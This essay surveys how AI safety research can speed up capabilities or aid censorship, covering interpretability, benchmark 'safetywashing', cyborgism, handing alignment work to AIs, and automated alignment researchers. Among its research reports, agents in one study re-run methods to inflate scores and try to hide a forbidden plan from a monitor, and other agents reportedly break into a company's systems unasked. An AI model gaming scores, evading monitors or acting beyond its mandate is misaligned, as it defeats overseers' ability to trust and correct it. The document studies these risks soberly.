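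*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes a case in which interpretability research informed new model designs. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came next. If a story mentions "Harry Potter" and later says "Harry", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely. The developers of H3, a model design published that December, drew on this research when working out how a model without the usual attention mechanism could recall earlier text. The developers of the later Hyena design also credited interpretability research.

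The attraction of H3 was that it could handle long texts cheaply. For a text of N tokens, the computing needed grows in proportion to

N² with attention, and N × log N with H3.

Going from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 therefore multiplies this cost by 10,000 with attention but by only about 170 with H3.

The case study predicted that such designs would probably not become the state of the art, and a commenter said that no capability advance of this kind had survived at larger scales. That now looks too confident. Mamba, a design from late 2023, builds on H3, and companies including Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. It is harder to say how much the research on induction heads contributed to these models, because H3 had many other sources.

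Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives further examples. Researchers found that image models were using patches of plain background as scratch space, and that giving the models a few spare tokens to use instead improved them. Potts is defending the field, so he counts these improvements in its favour, but he could not point to a comparable success in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI corrected it through further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's inner workings helped.

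Anthropic came closer to a safety success a month later, when it published its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers identified internal patterns that appeared when the model recognised a test. When they suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved worse. This is useful to know before releasing a model and would have been hard to learn from behaviour alone.

The researchers who debated publication in 2023 had less evidence. Some were reassured that interpretability had produced few capability gains. Others replied that it had not yet been much use for anything, and that tools good enough to detect deception would probably also be good enough to speed up AI progress. One of them, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand. He thought anyone with that understanding could probably build much better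 models than the ones companies had found by trial and error.

A commenter on the case study argued that interpretability was harmful overall because capabilities research is easier than alignment and has more people working on it, so most uses of a new insight will advance capabilities. Another commenter pointed out that this conclusion does not follow. A problem may be easy because there are already many ways to solve it, so one more adds little. If nobody knows any way to solve alignment, a single workable approach could be worth far more.

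Most proposals fell between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan suggested circulating risky results among a few trusted people and publishing safer ones on specialist forums or at conferences. They advised caution by default because nobody can take back a published idea, and because most people at a large conference want to improve AI rather than align it. Nate Soares wanted a larger closed community whose members would share results with each other and promise not to use them to make AI more capable.

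Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought that secrecy would do the field too much harm because it was small and needed academics, including some who were excited about capabilities. He suggested that researchers ask whether a result would directly help someone build a stronger model without adding to anyone's understanding, but he thought choosing what to work on mattered more than choosing where to publish. Stephen Casper similarly advised against starting most work that would be too risky to publish. It seems better to apply caution when choosing a project, because anyone who knows a secret result could leak it.

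### Avoiding capability externalities

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside (2022) focused mainly on which projects researchers choose. They thought researchers could avoid most *capability externalities*, which are gains in AI capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. This amounts to looking for projects with a dual-useness ratio near zero.

Their rule is to measure general capability alongside safety and look for methods that improve only safety. They illustrate it with *anomaly detection*, in which a model must detect images unlike any it was trained on. Models that classify ordinary images better also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher can report a safety gain just by building a better classifier. To count as a real safety advance, a method has to detect anomalies better than its classification accuracy would predict. Such methods are also needed, because the trend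 suggests that even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on their measure of anomaly detection.

The rule led them to favour some subjects over others. They recommended work on *adversarial robustness*, which protects models against inputs designed to fool them, because almost none of the papers on it had made models more accurate. Within truthfulness, they wanted researchers to work on honesty and *calibration* (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and leave accuracy to everyone else. They were much less keen on learning human preferences, as RLHF does, because people prefer smarter models. They proposed *machine ethics* instead, which would teach models about values such as fairness and keeping promises, and less about how to do other tasks.

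Capability tests may not measure all of the side effect, though. A method that makes a model harder to fool may leave its test scores unchanged and still make it safe enough to sell, and the sales pay for the next model. Hendrycks and Woodside accept this but think the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Steiner, who used robustness to unusual inputs as his standard example of dual-use research, was more worried about it.

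### The Safetywashing study

Hendrycks later helped test whether intuitions about which subjects are safe to research were reliable, in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). Researchers compare models using standard tests called *benchmarks*, and the paper tested whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to.

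They first needed a single measure of capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each test on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. In symbols, B is the table of scores, PC₁ is the list of weights, and the capability score of model i is

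(B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' scores.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8, or 80%. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

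| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
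| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Not guessing from stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the two alignment benchmarks, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, were about as closely related to capability as ordinary capability tests are. QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them to study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

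The results only partly supported Hendrycks and Woodside's advice. Scores on preference benchmarks correlated with capability, as they had warned, but so did scores on ETHICS, a benchmark for the field they had recommended instead. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, whereas MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. They warn against relying even on this distinction without measuring a benchmark's correlation with capability.

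How closely calibration tracked accuracy in language models depended on the measure. One measure of calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, but another, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation because it also depends on accuracy. Suppose one model is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but on yes-or-no questions the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has a better score of 0.09. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

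The study gives good reason to think that a rising score on some safety benchmarks is not by itself evidence of safety research, but it does not show that safety research speeds up capabilities. Its correlations show that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, whereas the worry about externalities is that a safety method could make models more capable. A technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it better at anything else, even though TruthfulQA scores and general capabilities usually rise together.

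A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good either, as Ren and colleagues point out, since a test that gave random scores would also have one. They count anything below 40% as low, which puts sycophancy (−66.8%) in the same group as stereotypes (28.5%). But the sycophancy figure shows a strong relationship in the wrong direction, which makes work on the problem urgent. The data are also too limited to support such a precise cut-off. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33% is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −10% to 65%, and the uncertainty is probably greater because several of the models came from the same families. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rankings may be different for current ones.

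### Alignment as a tool for censors

So far, the worry has been that alignment research helps people build stronger AI. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that successful alignment is also a risk, because the methods will serve anyone who controls the training. They start from a common definition of alignment, which refers to human intentions and values without specifying whose. They say some governments and companies already use the methods for censorship and manipulation.

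Every aligned model withholds or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need to separate misuse from ordinary safety work. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The second test is broad enough that it might cover a company that quietly trains its chatbot to avoid criticising the company's own products.

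They group the methods by when developers apply them. Before training, developers can filter the text a model learns from. This takes enormous resources but has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies remove material that conflicts with "core socialist values", and the Communist Party's newspaper has built a collection of approved training text.

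After this first stage of training, developers can use RLHF or written guidelines to shape a model's answers. A censor can choose sympathetic raters or rewrite the guidelines. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to test their models with 20,000 to 70,000 questions, and to prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse. About half of these refusal questions concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

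Once a model is in use, its owner can change its hidden instructions or filter its answers. This takes little time or money but is superficial. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk said he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model, Grok, and its answers soon moved towards his views, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of these changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

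There is strong evidence that people use these methods for political control, at least in China, where the law requires it, but weaker evidence that alignment research made much difference. Keyword lists and output filters are much older than chatbots, and Chinese censors used them on search engines and social media. Censorship can also arise without an alignment method. Ball and Hackemann report that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, because Chinese censorship has shaped the text available for training.

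Alignment research probably adds most to the danger through RLHF and instruction-following. A government can ban a foreign chatbot, as China has done, but a ban doesn't provide a replacement. Refusal training lets the government have a chatbot that helps with programming and homework but won't discuss Tiananmen Square. Grok's owner could change its politics with a few sentences only because earlier training had taught it to follow instructions.

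Better alignment may also remove a way around censorship. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions. Safety researchers try to prevent jailbreaks because criminals use them, but a student in a dictatorship might use one to ask about banned history, and a defence that worked perfectly against criminals would also block the student. Ball and Hackemann say others might see jailbreaks as a kind of insurance for freedom, like the private networks that people use to get around internet blocks.

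Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue. They also want independent tests that reveal what a model suppresses, even without its owner's help, and enough competing models for users to have a choice. And they want researchers to write more than a token sentence about misuse in their papers. The tests seem the most useful, because they could work on a model from a government that refuses to cooperate. Competing models do little for people whose government blocks them.

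### Critch on who will use the research

Andrew Critch, who has worked on existential risk for many years, makes an argument that covers both routes. He says that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it. Obedient AI can help a careless developer write code for a dangerous system. Interpretability tools help developers understand what they are building and so build it faster. A truthful AI will give truthful answers to someone who is making an unsafe AI.

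Critch also rejects the idea that research lies on a line from making AI safer to making it advance faster. He thinks advances in alignment almost always speed up AI, because companies immediately use them to make better products. But faster progress can sometimes be safer. If powerful AI arrives late, the world may by then have so much computing power that a new system could become very powerful almost at once. Critch was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it gave the public time to adjust.

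Critch advises researchers to work out who will use their ideas and for what. This is close to Steiner's tech-tree game, in which the value of a technology depends on the other players' policies. It has the same weakness, since a researcher in 2017 could hardly have predicted how Chinese regulators would use refusal training in 2024. Critch says he has no simple method to offer. Still, asking the question can change a decision in easier cases, such as when a researcher knows that one company will adopt a technique next month and can ask how the company will use it.

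### Is an AI that nobody can steer any safer?

The usual reply to both Critch and the censorship argument is that a powerful AI outside anyone's control would be no better than one under bad control. Ball and Hackemann themselves give this as a reason to continue alignment research. They cite reports of chatbots encouraging people to kill themselves and expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less supervision. In a more recent example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, an attack nobody had asked for.

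The strength of this reply depends on the system. Suppose a particular AI will exist whatever alignment researchers do. Let q be the chance that its developers can steer it, b the chance that whoever steers it has harmful aims, M the harm such a person would do with it, and L the harm it would do if nobody could steer it. Then

expected harm = (1 − q) × L + q × b × M

Alignment research increases q, which reduces the expected harm as long as b × M is less than L.

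For a future AI that might kill everyone if it escaped control, L is about as large as a harm can be, so steering it is better even if its owners may be bad. By contrast, an ordinary chatbot without alignment would give some offensive and dangerous answers, but a government that steered it could influence what hundreds of millions of people believe. Ball and Hackemann's argument is therefore strongest for existing products, and the reply to it is strongest for systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can't easily align only one kind of system, because they develop and test their methods for future systems on today's chatbots.

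The calculation also depends on the assumption that the AI will exist either way. If companies would hold back a system they couldn't steer, then alignment research adds to the danger by making the system fit to release. Companies have sometimes released poorly steered systems anyway. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 before it had applied RLHF, and Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that threatened its users. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in 2026 until it had stronger safeguards. Companies seem more willing to wait when they think a model is dangerous, and in those cases a better alignment method could shorten the wait.

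## Are AI tools that extend human thinking a safety concern?

AI tools that did some of alignment researchers' thinking would help them, but the same tools would also help engineers who are building more powerful AI. Supporters of such tools disagree about how much of the work people should still do themselves. *Cyborgism*, the 2023 proposal by Kees-Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus, would have a human decide every change of direction. Others now want AI systems to take over nearly all alignment research.

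### How cyborgism works

Cyborgism uses base models, which are text predictors that developers haven't yet trained with RLHF. *Cyborgism* lists four weaknesses of these models: they don't pursue goals, they don't stay coherent over a long document, they show little awareness of their real situation, and their output varies wildly between attempts.

A company that wants an AI assistant treats these weaknesses as faults to fix. But an AI without them would be close to an autonomous agent. Kees-Dupuis and janus expect such agents to eventually take control of the future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They would therefore leave the weaknesses alone and have a person supply what the model lacks.

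Their main example is Loom, a writing program that janus built for GPT-3. It works as follows:

1. The user writes an opening.
2. The model produces several continuations, and the program displays them together.
3. The user picks one and perhaps changes a few words.
4. The model continues from there. The program saves every branch in a tree, so the user can go back and try another.

janus typically chooses again within a paragraph, from fewer than five continuations on average but sometimes from a hundred. The largest of these trees runs to about 10,000 pages.

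Variation is useful here because a researcher can discard bad answers and needs only one good one, whereas a company selling a chatbot needs even its worst answers to be acceptable. If one continuation in 20 contains a useful idea, a batch of 40 has an 87% chance of containing at least one. The researcher still has to recognise the useful idea, which is harder in alignment than in programming because there is often no test to run.

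### Three ways it could fail

The tools might not help much. Kees-Dupuis and janus admit that most of their evidence is anecdotal, and janus reports that GPT-3 was too weak to be of great direct use in alignment research, though it helped with exploring ideas, drafting posts and simulating critics. The larger benefit was a better understanding of language models. For example, janus wrote about *chain-of-thought prompting* (having a model write out its reasoning before it answers) in 2020, two years before most people recognised its value.

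That example complicates the proposal, because developers later trained models to reason in this way, and the resulting reasoning models were a major advance in capabilities. Written reasoning has also helped safety researchers, including those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. There is no evidence that janus's notes influenced any company, but janus's close work with a model did lead to a dual-use discovery.

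Work on these tools might also turn into building agents. *Cyborgism* compares this to improving the accuracy of a missile. An engineer can refine the missile's shape and aiming system, but eventually the easiest improvement is a computer that lets it steer itself. Similarly, someone who wants a more useful writing tool will be tempted to record what its users choose and automate the choosing. The records would be easy to use, because a researcher's choices about which branches to keep or reject are the same kind of information that developers use to train a reward model in RLHF.

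The last danger is that capabilities researchers adopt the tools. Kees-Dupuis and janus call this the weakest link in their plan. They suggest looking for tools that suit only alignment research, which is wordier and more philosophical than capabilities research, but they expect most tools to help both. They would therefore avoid public demonstrations and products that people can use without training. If that were not enough, they would keep the code private, restrict access, or abandon the project. According to a comment on the post, the public version of Loom was old and hard to use, and newer versions were proprietary or not publicly available.

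They also admit that these barriers will probably be least effective for the most useful tools. A tool that makes research slightly faster is easy to keep within a small group because few outsiders want it. If a tool made research twice as fast, its users would publish more, other people would ask how, and a company could offer them a lot of money for the answer.

In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, alignment would be ready in 20 years and dangerous AI in 15. Suppose the tools make anyone who uses them 50% faster.

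| Who uses the tools | Alignment ready | Dangerous AI arrives | Alignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 years | 15 years | 5 years late |
| Alignment researchers only | 13.3 years | 15 years | 1.7 years early |
| Also a quarter of capabilities research | 13.3 years | 13.3 years | just in time |
| Everyone | 13.3 years | 10 years | 3.3 years late |

On these numbers, the tools no longer get alignment finished in time once a quarter of capabilities research uses them. If everyone uses them, alignment is still late, though by less than it would have been without them, but governments have five fewer years to pass laws or negotiate a treaty.

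### Is the human the only one steering?

*Cyborgism* argues that the human is in control because "the human is the only one steering". This claim is more plausible for a base model than for most AI systems. Developers train a base model only to predict text, so it should not give a worse prediction to push a document towards a goal. Models trained with RLHF behave more as if they have goals. janus almost always uses base models, but for practical reasons. Their varied output gives a user more to choose from, and models tuned as assistants are designed for a kind of exchange that seldom suits janus's work.

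Measured in bits, however, the user contributes little. Choosing one continuation out of eight supplies three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. English prose carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a paragraph of 500 letters contains about 500 bits, and nearly all of them come from the model. This doesn't settle who controls the direction of the text. A manager who only approves or rejects plans supplies one bit each time and may still determine a company's direction, though she can choose only among the plans that other people propose.

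The origin of Loom shows both the user's control and the model's influence. janus was using GPT-3 to write stories and wanted a program that could handle branching text. In one story, a character described a "Loom of Time", and a later branch produced its operating manual. janus takes this as evidence of control, because the manual would not have appeared without many selections that steered the text towards the problem of handling branches. But janus had not chosen or expected a manual, and the tool's name and some of the ideas behind it came from the model's text.

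Several commenters doubted the strong version of the claim. One supporter of the proposal wrote that it captured an important truth but wasn't always true, because some steering also happens inside the model's contributions. Another expected that if something went wrong, it would look more like a new goal that neither person nor machine had alone than like a struggle between them. A third described no longer sensing a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, as a video game player stops noticing the controller. janus had designed interfaces to produce this effect, but found that seeing many continuations together made each one feel more arbitrary and less moving.

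A careful user of Loom may still be in control, but nobody can confirm that just by checking that a person made every selection. Kees-Dupuis and janus accept that people might build systems in which the human is not really the source of the goals, and they say they still need a better definition of agency.

### The limit on speed

One commenter's only objection to *Cyborgism* was Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much faster a task becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes k times faster, then

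overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

If researchers delegate half their work to a tool that does it ten times faster, they finish about 1.8 times as fast. Even with an instantaneous tool, they could finish at most twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The commenter would have been very surprised if cyborgism made research even 50% faster. Even an instantaneous tool would have to do a third of the work to achieve that.

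The law assumes that the work stays the same, but Kees-Dupuis and janus mainly hope for kinds of thinking that people could not do before. A tool that helps someone find an otherwise inaccessible idea is worth more than the hours it saves. This reply is fair in principle, but janus's account contains no clear example in alignment research. Another commenter noted that the limit is also reassuring in one respect, because a person working with a passive model is too slow to improve it explosively.

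AI companies have run into the same limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law. A company in this position can hire reviewers, accept the delay, or let AI review the code. Schulman (2023), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, argued that companies run by AI could operate much faster than those run by people, which creates a strong economic incentive to let AI make more of the decisions. Researchers who follow cyborgism have to resist that incentive, which gets stronger as the models improve.

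### Should researchers bring forward the skills that alignment needs?

Suppose a careful company is three months ahead of a careless rival, and making its next system safe requires research that would take people 25 years. To finish before the rival catches up, the company must do the research 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, people could then do at most 1% of the work, even if AI did the rest instantly, so a human could not steer every paragraph.

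Greenblatt and Stastny have this kind of emergency in mind in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. They use "deferring" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing other risks and making strategic decisions. They think it would be much better to buy more time, and that deferring in a rush would be extremely risky. But if there is no more time, they think deferring may be the best option left.

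Greenblatt and Stastny want to defer to the weakest AI that can do the job. A weaker system is less likely to be *scheming*, or secretly working against its overseers, and people can check its work more easily. But AI may become dangerous in general before it becomes good at what safety research requires, including messy conceptual problems, judgement where feedback is poor, and strategy under uncertainty. Greenblatt and Stastny would therefore develop those skills sooner relative to more dangerous ones. If this worked, people could hand over the work earlier and to a less capable system, and the AI would have longer to deal with any risks.

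They expect some acceleration of AI in general and want to avoid as much of it as possible, so they favour improving narrow skills, such as philosophical reasoning, over making models more useful in general. They think the broader work would clearly speed up AI progress and might make sense only very late, if nothing else could remove the obstacle.

Greenblatt and Stastny use Amdahl's law to argue against waiting for a more powerful AI. If people need three months to prepare a safe handover and the AI must then do two years' worth of research, that research takes about five weeks at 20 times human speed and a day or two at 500 times. The preparation takes three months either way, so a much riskier system saves only about a month. The argument is weaker if the AI has 25 years of research to do, since that would take 15 months at the lower speed. Redwood Research replies that the first AI could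 itself decide when to hand over to a more capable one, and could find ways to gain time.

A 2026 reply to proposals of this kind argues that the same missing skills hold back both alignment research and AI development. Current models have poor judgement about what to believe, handle vague conceptual problems badly, and become unreliable when nobody can check the answer. An engineer trying to invent a better training method needs a model without those faults as much as a philosopher does.

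Training a model on a narrow skill may also improve its other abilities. According to the reply, training on logic puzzles has improved models' results on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking models to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, contributed to the development of reasoning models. The author would reconsider if someone could show that a method with no wider use improves a narrow skill.

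A further argument in the reply is that an AI that is good at alignment research is of little use for a handover if people cannot trust it to do the research honestly. Developers have not yet stopped models from flattering or misleading users. Ability will probably come anyway because companies want it, so it would be safer to work on trustworthiness. Faster AI progress would also hurt efforts that depend on calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause or building ways to verify an international agreement.

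Greenblatt and Stastny agree with much of this. They assume for the purposes of their post that other work has dealt with scheming, and they expect commercial incentives to solve many of the remaining problems. If they are right about incentives, their own proposal is less valuable, because it would only slightly speed up the development of skills that companies would soon develop anyway. Still, a few months could be decisive when the lead over a rival is only three months.

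The two sides disagree most about whether conceptual reasoning for alignment can improve separately from conceptual reasoning in general. The evidence from past training methods favours the reply. But they could also disagree about how much AI development depends on such reasoning. If companies make most of their progress by trying many variations and keeping what scores best, better philosophical judgement would help them less than it helps alignment researchers.

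### Automated researchers and measurable failures

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether AI could help alignment research the way it was already helping AI development. In the accompanying study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The agents outperformed human researchers.

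In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattery, obeying jailbreaks and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read existing research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. It could read the other agents' results before trying again.

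The score for each safety test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to increase the geometric mean of a method's scores across three to five tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test.

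For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a safety test the agents had never seen. The gains largely carried over to open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it appears from those figures. Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers with experience of the relevant faults up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each fault. Luck also probably inflates the best of 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about two and a half standard errors above their true value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge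 both problems and do not treat this as a direct comparison, but they do regard it as evidence that agents can produce more promising methods than people can, at about $4 an hour instead of $150.

They also started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. The human ideas made no clear difference. So for problems with good tests, the agents may not need the kind of steering that cyborgism is based on.

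The methods themselves seem to have done little to make the models more capable. Scores on general knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten faults, but the largest changes were losses. The ability to follow detailed instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. These methods still passed the check for lost capabilities because its samples were too small for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points to count as a failure. So the agents produced safety gains that would not obviously help anyone build stronger AI, though some came with losses in capability that a company might not accept.

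The system that found the methods is much more dual-use than the methods themselves. It proposes a change, trains a model, reads a score and tries again. An engineer could replace the safety tests with programming or mathematics tests and leave most of the system unchanged. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A dangerous fault might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and nobody can build a test for a fault they have not yet noticed.

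Even here, a monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had re-run the same method to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that pursued reward more strongly might.

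In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Over about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This test is closer to what a company would want from automated alignment, which is a system that helps align its successor. But the agents were working to improve results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so the score could overstate how safely the model would behave in use.

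### Two research questions without a score

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how far developers can control the personas, or characters, that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is receiving data unlike its training examples. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

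Each agent, again based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of access to the model, and separate funds for running experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They needed people to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators who forecast what would go wrong expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and they were too pessimistic.

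The research was still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, much like those of the original researchers, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents used less than half of their budget for the model.

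More feedback didn't help. The agents regularly sent drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents needed to rethink the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software led to much the same result.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, although both were confident in their verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which could do better. For now, the result suggests a role for people that the study of measurable faults did not. The agents most needed someone to tell them that a line of research was failing and to choose another, which is close to what the human in a cyborg is supposed to do.

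It also gives some support to the 2026 reply. The agents lacked judgement about evidence and about when to start again, two of the skills that Greenblatt and Stastny want to bring forward. This ruined a project on controlling language models and another on a general problem in machine learning. An AI with better judgement would probably be better at both kinds of work.

### What the 26% figure measures

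In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from 0, where AI has no part in a task, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

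Cyborgism does not fit neatly on this scale, because a Loom user relies on AI for most of the words but directs it much more closely than level 4 implies. Still, the change since February has been away from close human direction. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

The 26% figure does not measure how much faster Anthropic's research has become. If it were the share of time the work used to take, and Claude now did that part instantly, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of about 1.35 times from that part alone. The real effect could be smaller, because people still supervise, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*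 adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI work.

Anthropic's earlier evidence was weaker still. Its February risk report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

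### Does AI help alignment more than capabilities?

None of this evidence shows that agents help alignment research more than capabilities research. The agents that reduced deception and flattery had clear scores to improve, and agents have also done well on capability problems with clear scores. Kirgis and colleagues list several, including an automated search that beat a human baseline for training a small language model quickly. On their open-ended questions, the agents did the engineering well but made little progress towards an answer. Results differ much more by whether a problem has a clear score than by whether it concerns alignment or capabilities.

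Anthropic's figures on computing power come closest to comparing AI's role in safety work with its role in other AI research. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power for the company's AI research and development went to safety work. Safety's share of the computing power for AI-driven work was higher but still a minority, at about 12%. If the total includes the AI-driven work, computing power used for safety was about twice as likely as the rest to be AI-driven. That could mean that AI is especially useful for safety research, or only that safety teams have fewer people and delegate more. Raj also reports Anthropic's caution that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research takes a lot of time and little computing.

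A proper test would give the same agents alignment and capability problems that take human experts equally long, and measure how much time the agents save on each kind. The result would still depend on which problems the testers chose. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of leading AI development needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score. If it is mostly improving known scores, today's agents already help with most of what capabilities researchers do, while many of the hardest alignment problems have no score to improve.

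## Would more intelligent people make AI safer or more dangerous?

AI tools could bring more thinking to alignment research, and so could making people more intelligent through drugs, genetics or brain implants. Philosophers were debating the dangers of enhancing intelligence by 2008, mainly with nuclear and biological weapons in mind. Their arguments apply only partly to AI, because an AI disaster could happen without anyone intending it.

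### Persson and Savulescu's argument

In 2008 Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that *cognitive enhancement*, which improves abilities such as memory and reasoning, could help destroy humanity unless *moral enhancement* came with it. By moral enhancement they mean mainly strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. They think both have a biological basis, so that drugs or genetic changes might one day strengthen them. Their argument has five steps:

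1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. In a huge population, a few people will want to do so unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and won't be soon.
5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until moral enhancement is available.

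They concluded that research on moral enhancement was urgent, and that a safe and effective form of it should be compulsory.

The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse also shows how steps 2 and 3 work together. If N people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a probability p of using them, the chance that at least one does is again

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

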